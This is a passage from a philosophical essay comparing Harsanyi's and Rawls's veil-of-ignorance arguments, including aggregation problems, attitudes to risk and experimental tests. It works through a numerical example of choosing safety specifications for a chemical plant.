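This is a serious problem for anyone who wants preferences to be the source of all facts about well-being, but less so for someone who imposes the principle on the observer as an ethical rule, as Sen did with a similar condition. It is reasonable to require an observer who speaks for the residents to use their tastes. But the rule only covers comparisons within one person's life. Two observers who follow it can still disagree about how to weigh a gain for the residents against a gain for the operator.

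### Sympathy instead of empathy

Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, thinks Harsanyi went wrong earlier, by asking observers to imagine being another person. Someone born in 1980 could not have been born in the first century BC, so she cannot properly consider being Cleopatra. One could put her behind a veil, like a patient with amnesia who doesn't know her own name, but Adler objects that she would then lack information she needs for a well-considered preference, such as whether her upbringing has distorted her values.

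Greaves and Lederman are less worried. People can prefer to be someone else while knowing who they are, just as a sick person can prefer to be well while knowing they are sick. On their view, extended preferences don't need a veil.

Adler also objects that people can prefer a life for reasons unrelated to how well it goes. An observer who believes in punishment might rather be a wrongdoer who goes to prison than one who escapes, although the prisoner is worse off. Adler therefore replaces empathy with sympathy, an attitude of care for another person. To compare S3 and S4 for the residents, the observer imagines caring only about the residents and forms a preference between the two. This doesn't work for comparing the operator with the residents, because nobody can care only about each of two people at once. For those comparisons, Adler asks the observer to judge who is better off.

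Greaves and Lederman object that such a judgement is a belief about well-being, so it can't be what makes the comparison true. This objection matters less to people choosing a safety specification, who need comparisons they can defend more than a theory of what makes comparisons true. Adler also expects his observers to differ, so he needs a way to combine their judgements.

### Combining extended preferences that differ

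In earlier work Adler proposed that one life is at least as good as another only if every observer ranks it at least as high. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, point out that a single person who thinks education makes a life worse would then prevent us from saying that more education makes a life better. A similar problem arises with exchange rates at the plant. If some observers count a unit of the residents' utility as worth one unit of the operator's, and others count it as worth ten, they can't unanimously rank any two of the four specifications.

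The difficulty isn't confined to Adler's rule. Arrow had proved in the middle of the twentieth century that no method of combining individual rankings into one complete ranking satisfies a few mild conditions. Greaves and Lederman prove a related result, the Spinelessness Theorem, which allows the combined ranking to have gaps. They assume that extended preferences can vary widely and that the method meets these conditions:

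- If everyone strictly prefers one life to another, it is better.
- If one life is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.
- The method does not favour any observer over another.
- How two lives compare depends only on how the observers rank those two, which Arrow called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Every observer therefore has a veto. If one observer prefers the first of two lives, the method can never rank the second above it. Using the observers' utilities instead of their rankings brings back the original rescaling problem, now between observers, because each observer's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit.

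Greaves and Lederman recommend giving up the independence condition. The Borda count violates it, since it scores each life by its place in everybody's ranking. But if places in a ranking can measure well-being, we could use each person's ordinary ranking of outcomes and would not need extended preferences. Greaves and Lederman find the Kemeny–Young rule more promising. It picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the observers' rankings, counted over all pairs of lives. The rule would have to be adapted to use utilities, and they don't offer a finished version. In any case, the parties went behind the veil to choose an aggregation rule, but they already need one to agree on the comparisons that the choice requires.

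One way to compare utilities without extended preferences is the zero–one rule, which gives each person's worst outcome a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. At the plant, with the present controller as the worst outcome, the rule treats the operator's 40 as equal to the residents' 15, and S3 has the highest sum. This assumes that both sides have equally much at stake, which the residents could deny if their health is at risk and the operator stands to lose only profit. The exchange rate also depends on which options are on the list. If S4 were withdrawn, the residents' best result would be 14, and each of their units would be worth 2.86 of the operator's instead of 2.67.

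### Binmore: a shared standard that evolves

In *Game Theory and the Social Contract*, the game theorist Ken Binmore agrees with Harsanyi that people in the same society compare one another's gains in similar ways, but he attributes the similarity to culture. He calls extended preferences empathetic preferences. In his account, people often settle everyday questions of fairness with something like the veil, and they copy the standards of comparison used by those who do well out of it. Over time a society reaches an empathy equilibrium, in which nobody would gain by adopting a different standard. Everyone then shares the same standard, although neither psychology nor reason alone determines it.

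Binmore finds that the bargain struck behind the veil then coincides with the Nash bargaining solution, which he also expects the parties to reach without a veil. The plant example shows how this is possible. If the parties can draw lots and one unit of the residents' utility is worth 1.75 of the operator's, the draw between S2 and S3 that the Nash rule selects gives each side a weighted gain of 22.25. No other agreement gives the worse-off side as large a weighted gain, and none has a larger weighted sum. At this rate, the utilitarian, maximin and Nash rules can therefore all select the same draw.

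This would remove the conflict between the rules, but the rate depends on the parties' bargaining power. If the disagreement point were (10, 0), as in the earlier example, the rate at which the three rules agree would fall from 1.75 to 1.7. The residents would count for slightly less because the operator had a better fallback. Someone who wanted the veil to correct for accidents of power would have little reason to accept a standard that reflects them. An evolved standard may also be missing where it is most needed, such as when a foreign company builds a plant in a town it shares no history with.

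### What is left of the veil

Suppose three people behind the veil accept all of Harsanyi's premises and have exchange rates of 1, 2.67 and 10. The first chooses S1, the second S3 and the third S4. None of them is biased towards either party, but one person's choice cannot represent everyone's. They would have to bargain or vote, as they would have without the veil. Hiding their exchange rates from them would not help, because they would then have no way to compare the two lives.

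The veil can still settle some cases when people only roughly agree on how to compare utilities. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, models comparisons as an incomplete ranking, in which we can compare some people's conditions but not others. People whose exchange rates ranged from 2 to 4, for example, would all choose S3. But observers can compare the operator with the residents in nearly the same way and still choose differently. One with a rate of 1.6 would choose S1, and one with a rate of 1.8 would choose S3.

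## Why did Rawls say the parties would choose maximin, and what did Harsanyi answer?

Rawls tried to avoid the trouble over exchange rates by comparing people's shares of primary goods instead of their utility. In *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999, first published in 1971), these are basic rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions that support self-respect. The revised edition defines them as what people need as free and equal citizens, whatever their preferences. Two citizens with the same rights and income then count as equally well off, even if one is much harder to please.

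This measure works poorly for the chemical plant. Rawls treated health as a natural good, which institutions influence but don't distribute, so health is not on the list. A specification that endangered the residents' health might not count as making them worse off. Sen objected more generally that people need different amounts of the same goods to live equally well. A resident with asthma may need a much higher income than a healthy neighbour to be as well off.

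### The original position

Rawls called the situation behind his veil the original position. The parties there choose principles for the basic structure of their society, meaning its main political and economic institutions. They don't know their class, their talents or what they want from life. Unlike Harsanyi's observer, they also have no probabilities for being any particular person.

Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, explains the restriction as a ban on estimating what the veil hides. Rawls accepted probabilities based on particular facts, but not those based only on the principle of insufficient reason. On Gustafsson's reading, the parties may therefore still consider the risks people would face after the veil lifts, such as the chance that a sensor fails. Derek Parfit objected that an equal chance of being anyone would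 make the parties just as impartial. He seems right about impartiality, so Rawls has to defend the thicker veil on other grounds.

Parties who don't know the probabilities could still use a rule other than maximin. In *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate*, Peres (2021) lists four rules for choosing without probabilities. One is Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which Peres identifies with Harsanyi's position. Another is Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which Peres identifies with Rawls's position and which picks the option whose worst outcome is best. Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Leonid Hurwicz's rule weighs each option's best outcome against its worst.

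For the plant, we can again treat the residents as one person and take the utilities in the table as comparable. Laplace's rule selects S1 and Wald's selects S4. Savage's rule ties S1 with S2 because the largest possible regret is 13 under each, for a resident under S1 and for the operator under S2. Since the rules give different results, Rawls needed a reason to prefer Wald's.

### Three conditions for maximin

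Rawls held that maximin is a reasonable guide when three conditions hold:

1. The person choosing has no reliable probabilities.
2. They care little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes that they could hardly accept.

Rawls argued that the original position comes close to meeting all three conditions. The parties would secure a satisfactory life by choosing his two principles of justice. The first principle gives everyone equal basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair opportunity to reach the better positions and the inequalities bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged, a requirement called the difference principle. A utilitarian principle might allow some people's liberties to be sacrificed for a larger total of utility.

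In the choice between S1 and S4 at the plant, only the condition about probabilities holds. Even someone who knows there are nine residents and one operator has no factual basis for assuming a one-in-ten chance of being the operator.

The condition about small gains fails. S4 guarantees 15, and S1 would give the operator 40. If these figures are utilities, they already measure how much a person cares about the extra 25, which is nearly twice the 13 that the residents would lose. The condition might hold if the figures were incomes, since people usually care less about extra money the more they have.

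The condition about unacceptable outcomes also fails, because S1 leaves the residents slightly better off than the present controller does, and they already live with that controller. The condition would hold if the present controller were intolerable, or if S1 could cause a fatal leak.

Suppose S1 does risk such a leak and is worth −60 to the residents. Harsanyi's observer would then also reject S1, because its average value would be −10, and would choose S2. But the observer would still prefer S1 to S4 if the chance of being a resident were below a quarter. Someone who regarded the leak as intolerable would refuse S1 however small that chance was.

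Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, thinks this is the real disagreement between Rawls and Harsanyi. Harsanyi accepts the continuity axiom, which forbids such a refusal, and Daskal argues that a Rawlsian's most natural reply is to reject the axiom. The condition about small gains then becomes unnecessary, since no gain could justify the risk. But he doubts that many outcomes are bad enough, because people take painkillers for headaches despite a tiny risk that the drug will ruin their most important plans. He thinks rejecting continuity might support part of Rawls's principle of equal liberties but cannot support the difference principle.

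### Harsanyi's reply

Harsanyi attacked both the maximin decision rule and the difference principle, which are easy to confuse. The decision rule is a way for one person to choose without knowing what will happen, while the difference principle is a standard for judging inequalities between people in a society. The two coincide behind the veil, where the worst thing that can happen to a chooser is to become the worst-off person.

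Harsanyi (1975) argues against maximin as a decision rule in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* He imagines someone in New York with two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in the city. The other is an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago, but taking it means flying there, and the plane might crash. Maximin requires them to take the New York job, however unlikely a crash is. Harsanyi adds that a person who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street.

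Rawls had already agreed in 1974 that maximin is not a sensible general rule for choice under risk. The flight example also doesn't meet his conditions for using maximin, because accident records give the probability of a crash and the Chicago job is much better than the New York one. The example therefore shows that maximin needs special circumstances, as Rawls accepted, but not that the original position lacks them.

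Harsanyi's objection about probabilities is more serious. He argued that anyone whose choices are consistent acts as if they assigned probabilities, whether or not they know any. Someone who follows maximin acts as if they were almost certain to be the worst-off person. At the plant, an expected-utility maximiser would choose S4 over the other three only if the chance of being the operator is at most one in six. If there is only one resident, it is hard to see why being that resident should be at least five times as likely as being the operator. With nine residents, though, Harsanyi's observer also chooses S4.

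Harsanyi justified the equal probabilities in two ways. The first is the principle of insufficient reason, which Rawls rejected. The second, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also give, is the moral claim that everyone counts equally. Rawls's ban on unsupported estimates doesn't apply to the second justification, because the equal chance is then not an estimate. The argument then depends on a moral premise, but Rawls also relied on moral judgements when he decided what the parties may know.

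Harsanyi argues against the difference principle with an example of two patients who have pneumonia when there is only enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would live a few more months with the drug. Harsanyi says that the difference principle would require giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is less fortunate, while common sense and utilitarianism favor giving it to the otherwise healthy patient.

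The result of the example depends on how we measure who is worst off. If we count only the time each patient has left, whoever goes without the drug dies at once, so the worst-off person does equally badly either way. Harsanyi notes that Rawls preferred a more exact version of the principle, which breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst-off person. That version gives the drug to the otherwise healthy patient. If we also count the cancer itself, the cancer patient is worse off whoever gets the drug, so the principle gives that patient the drug, as Harsanyi says.

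Rawls also answered more generally that the difference principle applies to the basic structure of society, not to small cases like this one. Harsanyi found it implausible that basic moral principles should depend on the number of people involved. Rawls could reply that institutions which shape whole lives raise different questions from a doctor's choice between two patients. But then the difference principle doesn't apply directly to the plant either. Anyone using maximin for a safety specification would have to argue that the specification is part of the basic structure, or defend maximin another way.

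### Reasons that do not rely on the decision rule

Rawls came to think that he had encouraged readers to confuse the maximin decision rule with the difference principle. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) calls them "two very different things" and tries to defend the difference principle without the decision rule. In *Reply to Alexander and Musgrave*, published the same year, Rawls (1974) treats risk aversion "as a consequence, not as an assumption". The parties choose cautiously because of what they don't know and what they could lose, not because they are timid by temperament.

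Rawls (2001) goes further in *Justice as Fairness*, saying that an argument from a psychological aversion to uncertainty would be very weak. He splits the argument into two comparisons. In the first, the parties choose between his two principles and the principle of average utility. In the second, the alternative to his principles is a mixed view, which keeps equal liberties and fair opportunity but replaces the difference principle with the principle of average utility, combined with a guaranteed minimum. Only the second comparison tests the difference principle itself, and there Rawls argues from publicity, reciprocity and stability.

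One of Rawls's arguments relies on what he called the strains of commitment. The parties are making a binding agreement, so they shouldn't agree to anything they might be unable to honour. Under a utilitarian principle, some people may have to accept poor prospects all their lives because others gain more. At the plant, the residents would have to accept a gain of 2 under S1 so that the operator could have 40.

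One might answer that S4 strains the operator, who gives up 25 so that the residents can gain 13. Rawls thought such a loss was easier to accept, because anyone who gives something up under the difference principle still has at least as much as the people they gave it up for. That seems plausible, but it is a psychological claim, and someone who expected a large gain may resent losing it.

Rawls used "publicity" to mean that everyone should know which principles govern their society and why. He thought people could judge more easily whether an inequality helps the least advantaged than whether it raises average utility, and would find it easier to respect themselves if they knew others did not want to gain at their expense. Peres likewise argues that maximin is simple enough for people to agree on, and that it fits the common expectation that we should be prudent when deciding for others.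 But this simplicity depends on an agreed measure of advantage. In the plant table, finding the smaller of two numbers is no easier than adding them, and the smaller number changes if we move the zero point of the residents' scale.

A principle is stable if people who grow up under it come to support it. Rawls based his case for the difference principle's stability on reciprocity. Starting from an equal division, the principle lets some people have more only if those with less also benefit, so everyone has a reason to support it. A utilitarian principle may require people to accept less so that strangers can gain, which takes much more sympathy.

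### Is a satisfactory minimum enough?

A defender of Rawls need not assume that the parties are extremely cautious, and can say instead that they want to be sure of a life they can accept. This is a good reason to reject an unrestricted utilitarian principle, but it does not show that the parties should maximise the minimum. Suppose the operator and the residents agree to maximise the sum, provided that each side gains at least 10. They would then adopt S2. If 10 is enough for an acceptable life, nobody has reason to insist on S4 for fear of an intolerable outcome.

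In the preface to the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls accepts that the case for the difference principle is "less evident" than the case for equal liberties and fair opportunity. In 2001 he still argued that a minimum covering only basic needs would not be enough. It might keep the least advantaged from becoming resentful and rebellious, but they could still withdraw from public life because they felt society had no place for them.

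The obvious response is to raise the minimum. But Rawls had also pointed out that the mixed view doesn't tell us where to set it, and that people who keep adjusting it as circumstances change may be following the difference principle without realising it. This objection has some force at the plant, where a minimum of 10 leads to S2, 14 to S3 and 15 to S4. But it does not show that 15 is the right minimum. Someone who thinks the residents would be secure at 14 can reasonably choose S3, which gives the operator 5 more than S4 does.

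### Gustafsson's cases

Gustafsson argues that the parties would reject the difference principle even if they had no probabilities of being particular people, because in some cases it gives everybody worse prospects. Suppose a society consists of Alice and Bob, who could each represent half the population. Under one set of institutions, a fair coin toss gives one of them a well-being of 5 and the other 1. Under another, each gets 2 for certain. If we judge each possible result by its worst-off person, the coin toss is worth 1 and the certain result is worth 2, so the principle selects the certain result. But the coin toss gives each of them an expected well-being of 3. The parties can see that this version of the principle gives both Alice and Bob worse prospects, so they don't need to know how likely they are to be either.

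Another version of the principle ignores probabilities altogether. Gustafsson applies it to a choice between a gamble, with a 99% chance that Alice and Bob both get 101 and a 1% chance that both get 1, and a certain result in which Alice gets 2 and Bob gets 3. The principle favours the certain result because the lowest payoff there is 2, compared with 1 in the gamble. This avoids a risk that Alice and Bob would share equally, but it creates inequality and gives both of them far worse prospects.

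Under Rawls's own version, the best option is the one that gives the worst-off person the highest expected well-being. That is the coin toss in the first case and the 99% chance in the second. Gustafsson therefore adds a two-stage case. One set of institutions gives Alice and Bob 4 each. The other leads to a fair coin toss that leaves one with 9 and the other with 1, but society can switch afterwards to an arrangement that gives each of them 3.

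The coin toss offers each person an expected 5, so the principle favours it at first. Once the coin has landed, someone has only 1, so the principle favours switching, and both end up with 3. A society that foresees this will choose the certain 4. Either way, both have worse prospects than if they had tossed the coin and kept to the result.

The society could avoid this by committing to the plan that was best at the start. Gustafsson replies that there is no natural starting point, since societies have no exact founding date and generations overlap. Rawls also required that people reach the same principles whenever they enter the original position.

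None of this assumes that the parties are indifferent to risk. The coin-toss cases require only that people sometimes prefer a gamble to a certainty, as almost anyone would prefer a coin toss between $1,000 and $2,000 to $1,001 for sure.

Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, reply that Gustafsson begs the question in favour of utilitarianism by assuming that what is rational for an individual is also rational for a group. Chung (2021), in *On Choosing the Difference Principle Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, also rejects his conclusion and calls his examples contrived. But Gustafsson relies on each person having better prospects, which self-interested parties would care about, and does not add one person's gains to another's.

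Rawls has a better reply to the two-stage case in the strains of commitment. If a well-being of 1 is intolerable, the parties cannot honestly promise to keep to the result of the toss, and the certain 4 is the best they can get. But if we add 100 to every figure, the loser of the toss has 101. Both parties could then keep the promise, yet the difference principle would still require them to break it.

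## Does the veil settle the rule, or only return the attitude to risk that was put in?

Harsanyi's observer averages the possible outcomes. Rawls's parties look only at the worst one, because Rawls thought the original position came close to meeting his three conditions for maximin. Many attitudes to risk lie between these two, and each leads to a different rule. If nothing about the veil favours one attitude over the others, the rule people choose behind it will reflect how cautious they already were.

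### A scale of caution

Economists often measure caution with a single number, ρ (rho). Someone who has an equal chance of being each party, and whose caution is ρ, picks the option that maximises

$$W_\rho(x) = \sum_i \frac{u_i(x)^{1-\rho}}{1-\rho} \quad (\rho \neq 1), \qquad W_1(x) = \sum_i \log u_i(x)$$

Here $u_i(x)$ is party *i*'s gain over the present controller. The higher ρ is, the faster extra gains lose importance as a party gains more. If one party has already gained twice as much as another, a small extra gain to the first counts the same as an equal gain to the second when ρ is 0, half as much when ρ is 1, and a quarter as much when ρ is 2.

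At ρ = 0 the formula is the utilitarian sum. At ρ = 1 it gives the Nash rule, because adding up logarithms ranks options in the same order as multiplying the gains. As ρ grows without limit, it approaches maximin. For the chemical plant, counting the residents as one person and comparing the two sides' units one for one, the choice changes at these points:

| Specification chosen | Caution (ρ) |
|---|---|
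| S1 | Below 0.27 |
| S2 | 0.27 to 0.83 |
| S3 | 0.83 to 10.6 |
| S4 | Above 10.6 |

S4 requires extreme risk aversion. Someone with ρ = 10.6 would accept a sure gain of about 2.2 instead of an even chance of 40 or 2. That might make sense if 2 were a disaster, but under S1 an outcome of 2 is better than the present controller.

If the parties' gains are measured in von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, Harsanyi's premises require ρ to be 0. An observer with a higher ρ must either take the gains to be measured in something else, such as welfare, or dislike the gamble over identity more than ordinary gambles, as the observer in Grant and colleagues' model does.

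### The Nash rule as a choice behind the veil

The Nash rule picks the same option whatever units the two scales use, so observers with ρ = 1 will all make the same choice even if they disagree about exchange rates. No other value of ρ has this advantage.

The choice depends instead on the starting point from which gains are measured. Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura derived the same product in 1979 without a veil, from axioms for ranking social states. They measured gains from a state that is among the worst imaginable for everybody, rather than from the outcome if negotiations fail. Suppose that state is 10 units below the present controller for both parties at the plant. The products become 600 for S1, 740 for S2, 720 for S3 and 625 for S4, so the choice moves from S3 to S2. An observer with ρ = 1 therefore still needs a reason to choose one starting point over another.

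### Caution and priority for the worse off

Choosing cautiously behind the veil does not always favour people who are worse off. The economists Juan Moreno-Ternero and John Roemer argued in 2008 that when people differ in how well they can turn wealth into well-being, the veil can recommend divisions of wealth that conflict with giving priority to the worse off.

Suppose an observer has 100 units of wealth to divide between two people. One gets a unit of well-being from each unit of wealth, and the other, who has a disability, gets half a unit. If the observer's risk aversion, ρ, is 0.5, the observer gives the disabled person 33 units and the other person 67. The observer dislikes risk, but the extra well-being from giving wealth to the person who benefits more from it outweighs that caution. The shares are equal at ρ = 1, and the disabled person gets more only when ρ is above 1, for example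 59 units at ρ = 2.

Moreno-Ternero and Roemer's result counts against the veil only for people who already believe in giving priority to the worse off. A utilitarian would say that the observer has put the wealth where it does the most good. But the result does rule out one defence of the veil, that any reasonable amount of caution will protect whoever is worst placed.

### Buchak's default attitude

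The formula with ρ makes extra gains count for less as a party has more. The philosopher Lara Buchak instead lets the weight of a gain depend on how likely it is. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, starts with the worst outcome, which the person is certain to get at least. She then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight *r(p)*, where *p* is the probability of doing at least that well. The weight is 0 for an impossible improvement and 1 for a certain one, and it never falls as the probability rises. For two equally likely positions, the value of an option is

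$$\text{worst} + r(\tfrac{1}{2}) \times (\text{best} - \text{worst})$$

The formula gives the ordinary average if *r*(½) is ½ and maximin if it is 0. A cautious person's value is somewhere in between. At *r*(½) = 0.3, S1 is worth 13.4, S2 15.1, S3 15.8 and S4 15, so the observer chooses S3. The observer chooses S4 only if *r*(½) is below one sixth, S2 only if it is between 0.36 and 0.38, and S1 if it is above 0.38.

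Buchak thinks that many attitudes to risk are rational, so she has to say which one the parties should use. She looks at how we choose for other people. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and the cause is equally likely to be a spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle very painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and help a pulled muscle a little. He might reasonably choose heat for himself, but if we don't know his attitude to risk, we should use ice.

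Her Risk Principle says that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. She defends it by considering how we could justify the choice to him afterwards. Suppose a man has either a muscle spasm, which heat would relieve, or a pulled muscle, which heat would make intensely painful. If we apply heat and the muscle is pulled, it sounds irresponsible to tell him that heat would have worked wonders on a spasm. But if we withhold heat and he has a spasm, we can fairly answer that he might have had a pulled muscle. People in bad outcomes are owed a stronger justification, but people in good outcomes are owed one too, so she does not go as far as maximin.

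Applied behind the veil, the principle gives what she calls relative prioritarianism. Everyone's interests count, but the interests of people who rank lower in the distribution count for more. A policy that leaves the worse off with less can still be justified if it helps the better off by much more.

The argument depends on a limit to reasonable caution, and Buchak admits that we may be unable to draw a precise one. At the plant, the choice between S3 and S4 depends on whether an *r*(½) below one sixth is reasonable. She also allows that readers could put in a different attitude to risk. Risk-neutral parties would choose utilitarianism, and maximally cautious ones would choose maximin. If we gave the parties the typical attitude of people in our society, the very worst off and the very best off would both get extra weight. She calls the argument "a template for deriving rules of distributive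 ethics", which seems right. The Risk Principle is a moral claim about what we owe to strangers, and most of the conclusion comes from it.

### Two objections to Buchak

*Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) argues that when the outcomes themselves are uncertain, her method recommends choices that go against everyone's preferences and choices that are sure to produce worse distributions.

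We can construct a case of the first kind with *r(p) = p²*, one of Buchak's own examples of a cautious attitude. Suppose one specification gives the operator 100 and the residents 10. A second gives the operator 99 and the residents an 80% chance of 15, and otherwise nothing. If the residents have this cautious attitude, the gamble is worth 9.6 to them, so both parties prefer the first specification. But an observer with the same attitude and an equal chance of being either party values the first at 32.5 and the second at 33.15. The risk that the residents get nothing matters about half as much to the observer as to the residents, because the observer might be the operator, while the chance of a better result keeps most of its weight.

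This is a serious problem for choosing safety specifications, since their purpose is to control uncertain harms. One could evaluate each party's prospects using that party's own attitude to risk and then apply the weights, but that would no longer treat the social choice as one gamble behind the veil.

Paul Weithman raises a different worry in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (2025). He points out that an equal chance of being each person doesn't give the parties enough to calculate with, because they must also know which social positions each principle would create and how many people would fill them. He doubts that anyone could know this about a whole society. The wages needed to fill essential jobs, for example, depend on how much people value leisure and on what they see others getting. Maximin, by contrast, needs only the prospects of the worst off.

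Buchak answered in 2023 that knowing the sizes of social classes, if we could, would not bias anybody, so there is no reason to hide them. Weithman agrees that it would not bias anybody but thinks that impartiality is not enough. We need first principles of justice partly to criticise the features of our own society that produce its classes. If the parties choose a principle because of those features, they take the features for granted.

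His objection has less force for the plant, because anyone can count the neighbours. Weithman himself says that Buchak's framework may suit narrower questions, such as how to distribute scarce medical resources. Some difficulty remains, because if S1 led half the families to move away, the chance of being a resident would depend on the specification under discussion.

### Mixing Harsanyi and Rawls

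Economists Thibault Gajdos and Feriel Kandil try to do without Harsanyi's equal chances while leaving open how cautious the observer is. The observer in Gajdos and Kandil (2008), *The ignorant observer*, treats every probability distribution over identities as possible, including those that make one person certain. From a set of axioms they derive the formula

$$V = \theta \min_i v_i + (1-\theta)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i$$

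Here θ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the observer dislikes not knowing the probabilities, and $v_i$ is person *i*'s utility, rescaled so that the best possible result has the same utility for everyone, and so does the worst. The formula gives Harsanyi's average when θ = 0 and Rawls's maximin when θ = 1. For two people, it has the same form as Buchak's, with *r*(½) equal to (1 − θ)/2.

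They conclude that impartiality cannot decide between Harsanyi and Rawls. In their view, Harsanyi assumed a neutral attitude to missing information and Rawls an extremely averse one, and neither attitude is rationally required.

They do argue for a θ strictly between 0 and 1. At θ = 1, an observer would be at least as happy to be the worst-off person for certain as to have no idea who they will be, which seems very unlikely. At θ = 0, an observer would be indifferent between giving one of two people everything and giving each of them half, which Diamond objected to.

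This leaves a large range, and every θ in it has a smaller version of Diamond's problem. If a third person gets nothing whatever happens, the formula assigns the same value to giving 1 to the first person as to giving ½ each to the first two.

The rescaling works like the zero–one rule, and it narrows the choice at the plant more than θ does. If the present controller is everyone's worst result, the observer chooses S3 when θ is below about 0.22 and S2 when θ is higher, but never S1 or S4. At θ = 1 the formula is the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, since it compares what fraction of its best result each party gets.

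But this depends on an axiom that everyone can reach the same range of well-being. Gajdos and Kandil consider the objection that a disabled person might not be able to, and answer that the alternatives can include a state in which the person is not disabled. A resident with asthma could ask why an alternative that nobody can bring about should affect how much their gains count.

### Does it depend on enforcement?

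Binmore thinks that Harsanyi and Rawls disagree because they implicitly make different assumptions about enforcement. His parties bargain behind the veil and maximise expected utility, so his argument doesn't rely on different attitudes to risk. If an outside authority will hold the parties to the agreement after they learn who they are, they agree on the utilitarian outcome. Without such an authority, anyone disappointed with the result can demand to go back behind the veil and bargain again. An agreement then lasts only if nobody wants to reopen it, which requires equal gains for the parties, measured by the society's shared standard of comparison.

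If a unit counts the same for both sides at the plant, a resident who gets 2 under S1 would gain by going back behind the veil, where S1 is worth 21. The same is true under S2, where the resident gets 10 and going back is worth 18.5, and under S3, where the resident gets 14 and going back is worth 17. Under S4 both sides get 15, and neither would gain by going back. The choice behind the veil would therefore be S1 if the plant had to keep the specification for its lifetime, and S4 if either side could reopen it.

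This works only if the disappointed party's demand has some force. An operator that already has permission to run S1 might ignore it, and the residents would then need a court or regulator, the kind of authority Binmore assumes is missing in his egalitarian case. He relies on people's willingness to follow a shared custom of fairness, which seems reasonable for neighbours who depend on one another but much less so for a company that could sell the plant and leave. Still, if he is right, two groups with the same attitude to risk should choose different rules if only one can enforce its agreements.

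### Chung's attempt to avoid the decision rule

If one principle made everybody better off than another, the parties would choose it whatever they thought about risk or probabilities. Chung argues that utilitarianism can make everybody better off than Rawls's principles would.

In his model, a more advantaged group earns β times as much per hour as a less advantaged one. Everyone's well-being is the square root of their income plus their hours of leisure. The government taxes the more advantaged group and gives the money to the other, and then each group decides how long to work.

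With β = 4, the utilitarian tax rate is 37.5%, and the highest rate Chung takes Rawls's principles to allow is 75%. The higher tax raises less money because it discourages the more advantaged group from working. Leaving out the leisure everyone starts with, the two groups have a well-being of 0.63 and 1.19 under utilitarianism, compared with 0.25 and 1 under Rawls's principles. Chung finds that both groups do better under utilitarianism whenever β is above 3. He thinks such values are realistic, since the richest fifth of Americans had about nine times the average income of the poorest fifth in the 2010s.

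However, the result depends on the less advantaged group working a negative number of hours. In Chung's formula, their working time is (1 − β²*t*(1 − *t*))/4, where *t* is the tax rate. With β = 4 this is −0.69 at the utilitarian rate and −0.5 at the difference principle's rate, although the model does not allow hours below zero. If we set the hours to zero, the utilitarian rate becomes about 28% and the difference principle's rate becomes 50%. The less advantaged group has 0.89 under utilitarianism and 1 under the difference principle, while the more advantaged group has 0.72 and 0.5. With this correction the less advantaged group does better under the difference principle at every value of β above 1, so the parties again need an attitude to risk.

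Chung's strategy could still work in another model, and Chung is right that the parties should consider how people will respond to a rule. But the strategy cannot help at the plant, where no specification is better than another for both sides.

### How far the veil narrows the choice

The veil reduces the disagreement in some cases. If the plant has one operator and nine residents, even Harsanyi's observer chooses S4, which gives everyone 15 for certain. Anyone averse to risk will choose it too, so Harsanyi and Rawls agree, as does everyone between them on either the ρ scale or Buchak's.

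The number of people matters more here than how cautious the observers are. All of these observers prefer S4 as long as there are at least six residents. But this assumes that the operator is one person, not a company with hundreds of employees and shareholders, and that a unit of the operator's gain is worth no more than a unit of a resident's. With nine residents, a risk-neutral observer would switch to S3 if a unit of the operator's gain were worth more than 1.8 units of a resident's.

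With one person on each side, the veil settles less, but a group of moderately cautious people would probably still agree on S3, because it is the best option for every ρ between 0.83 and 10.6. People who are nearly neutral to risk would insist on S1, and impartiality alone doesn't show that they are wrong. If the veil also hid people's attitudes to risk, as Rawls's does, they would have no basis for choosing until someone supplied an attitude from outside.

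An attitude to risk may also not be the right thing to supply. The philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve point to evidence that people will accept trade-offs between their own possible futures that they would not impose between different people. Buchak answers that her parties use the caution we owe to strangers rather than their own, so they can be more protective of others than of themselves. This explains why the two attitudes could differ, but it also means that anyone who wants to know how much the residents may lose for the operator's benefit has to decide what strangers are owed before going behind the veil.

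## What do people choose when experimenters put them behind a veil?

Rawls expected people who don't know their position to choose whatever is best for the worst-off, while Harsanyi expected them to choose the highest average. Since the 1980s, researchers have tested both predictions by asking volunteers to choose a principle or a division of money before learning which share is theirs. Nobody tells the volunteers what attitude to take to risk or to strangers, so the experiments also show which attitudes they bring.

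### A guaranteed floor

Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, set up small groups to resemble Rawls's original position. Participants learned about several principles for distributing income, discussed them and tried to agree unanimously on one. The principles included the difference principle, maximizing average income, and maximizing average income subject to a guaranteed minimum, or floor. The experimenters then used the chosen principle to select from a set of possible distributions and paid each participant according to a randomly drawn place in the selected distribution.

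Rawls predicted that people would agree unanimously and choose the difference principle. Frohlich and colleagues found that groups could reach a consensus but overwhelmingly preferred the highest average with a floor. They concluded that people care about both the worst-off and how much everyone else could gain.

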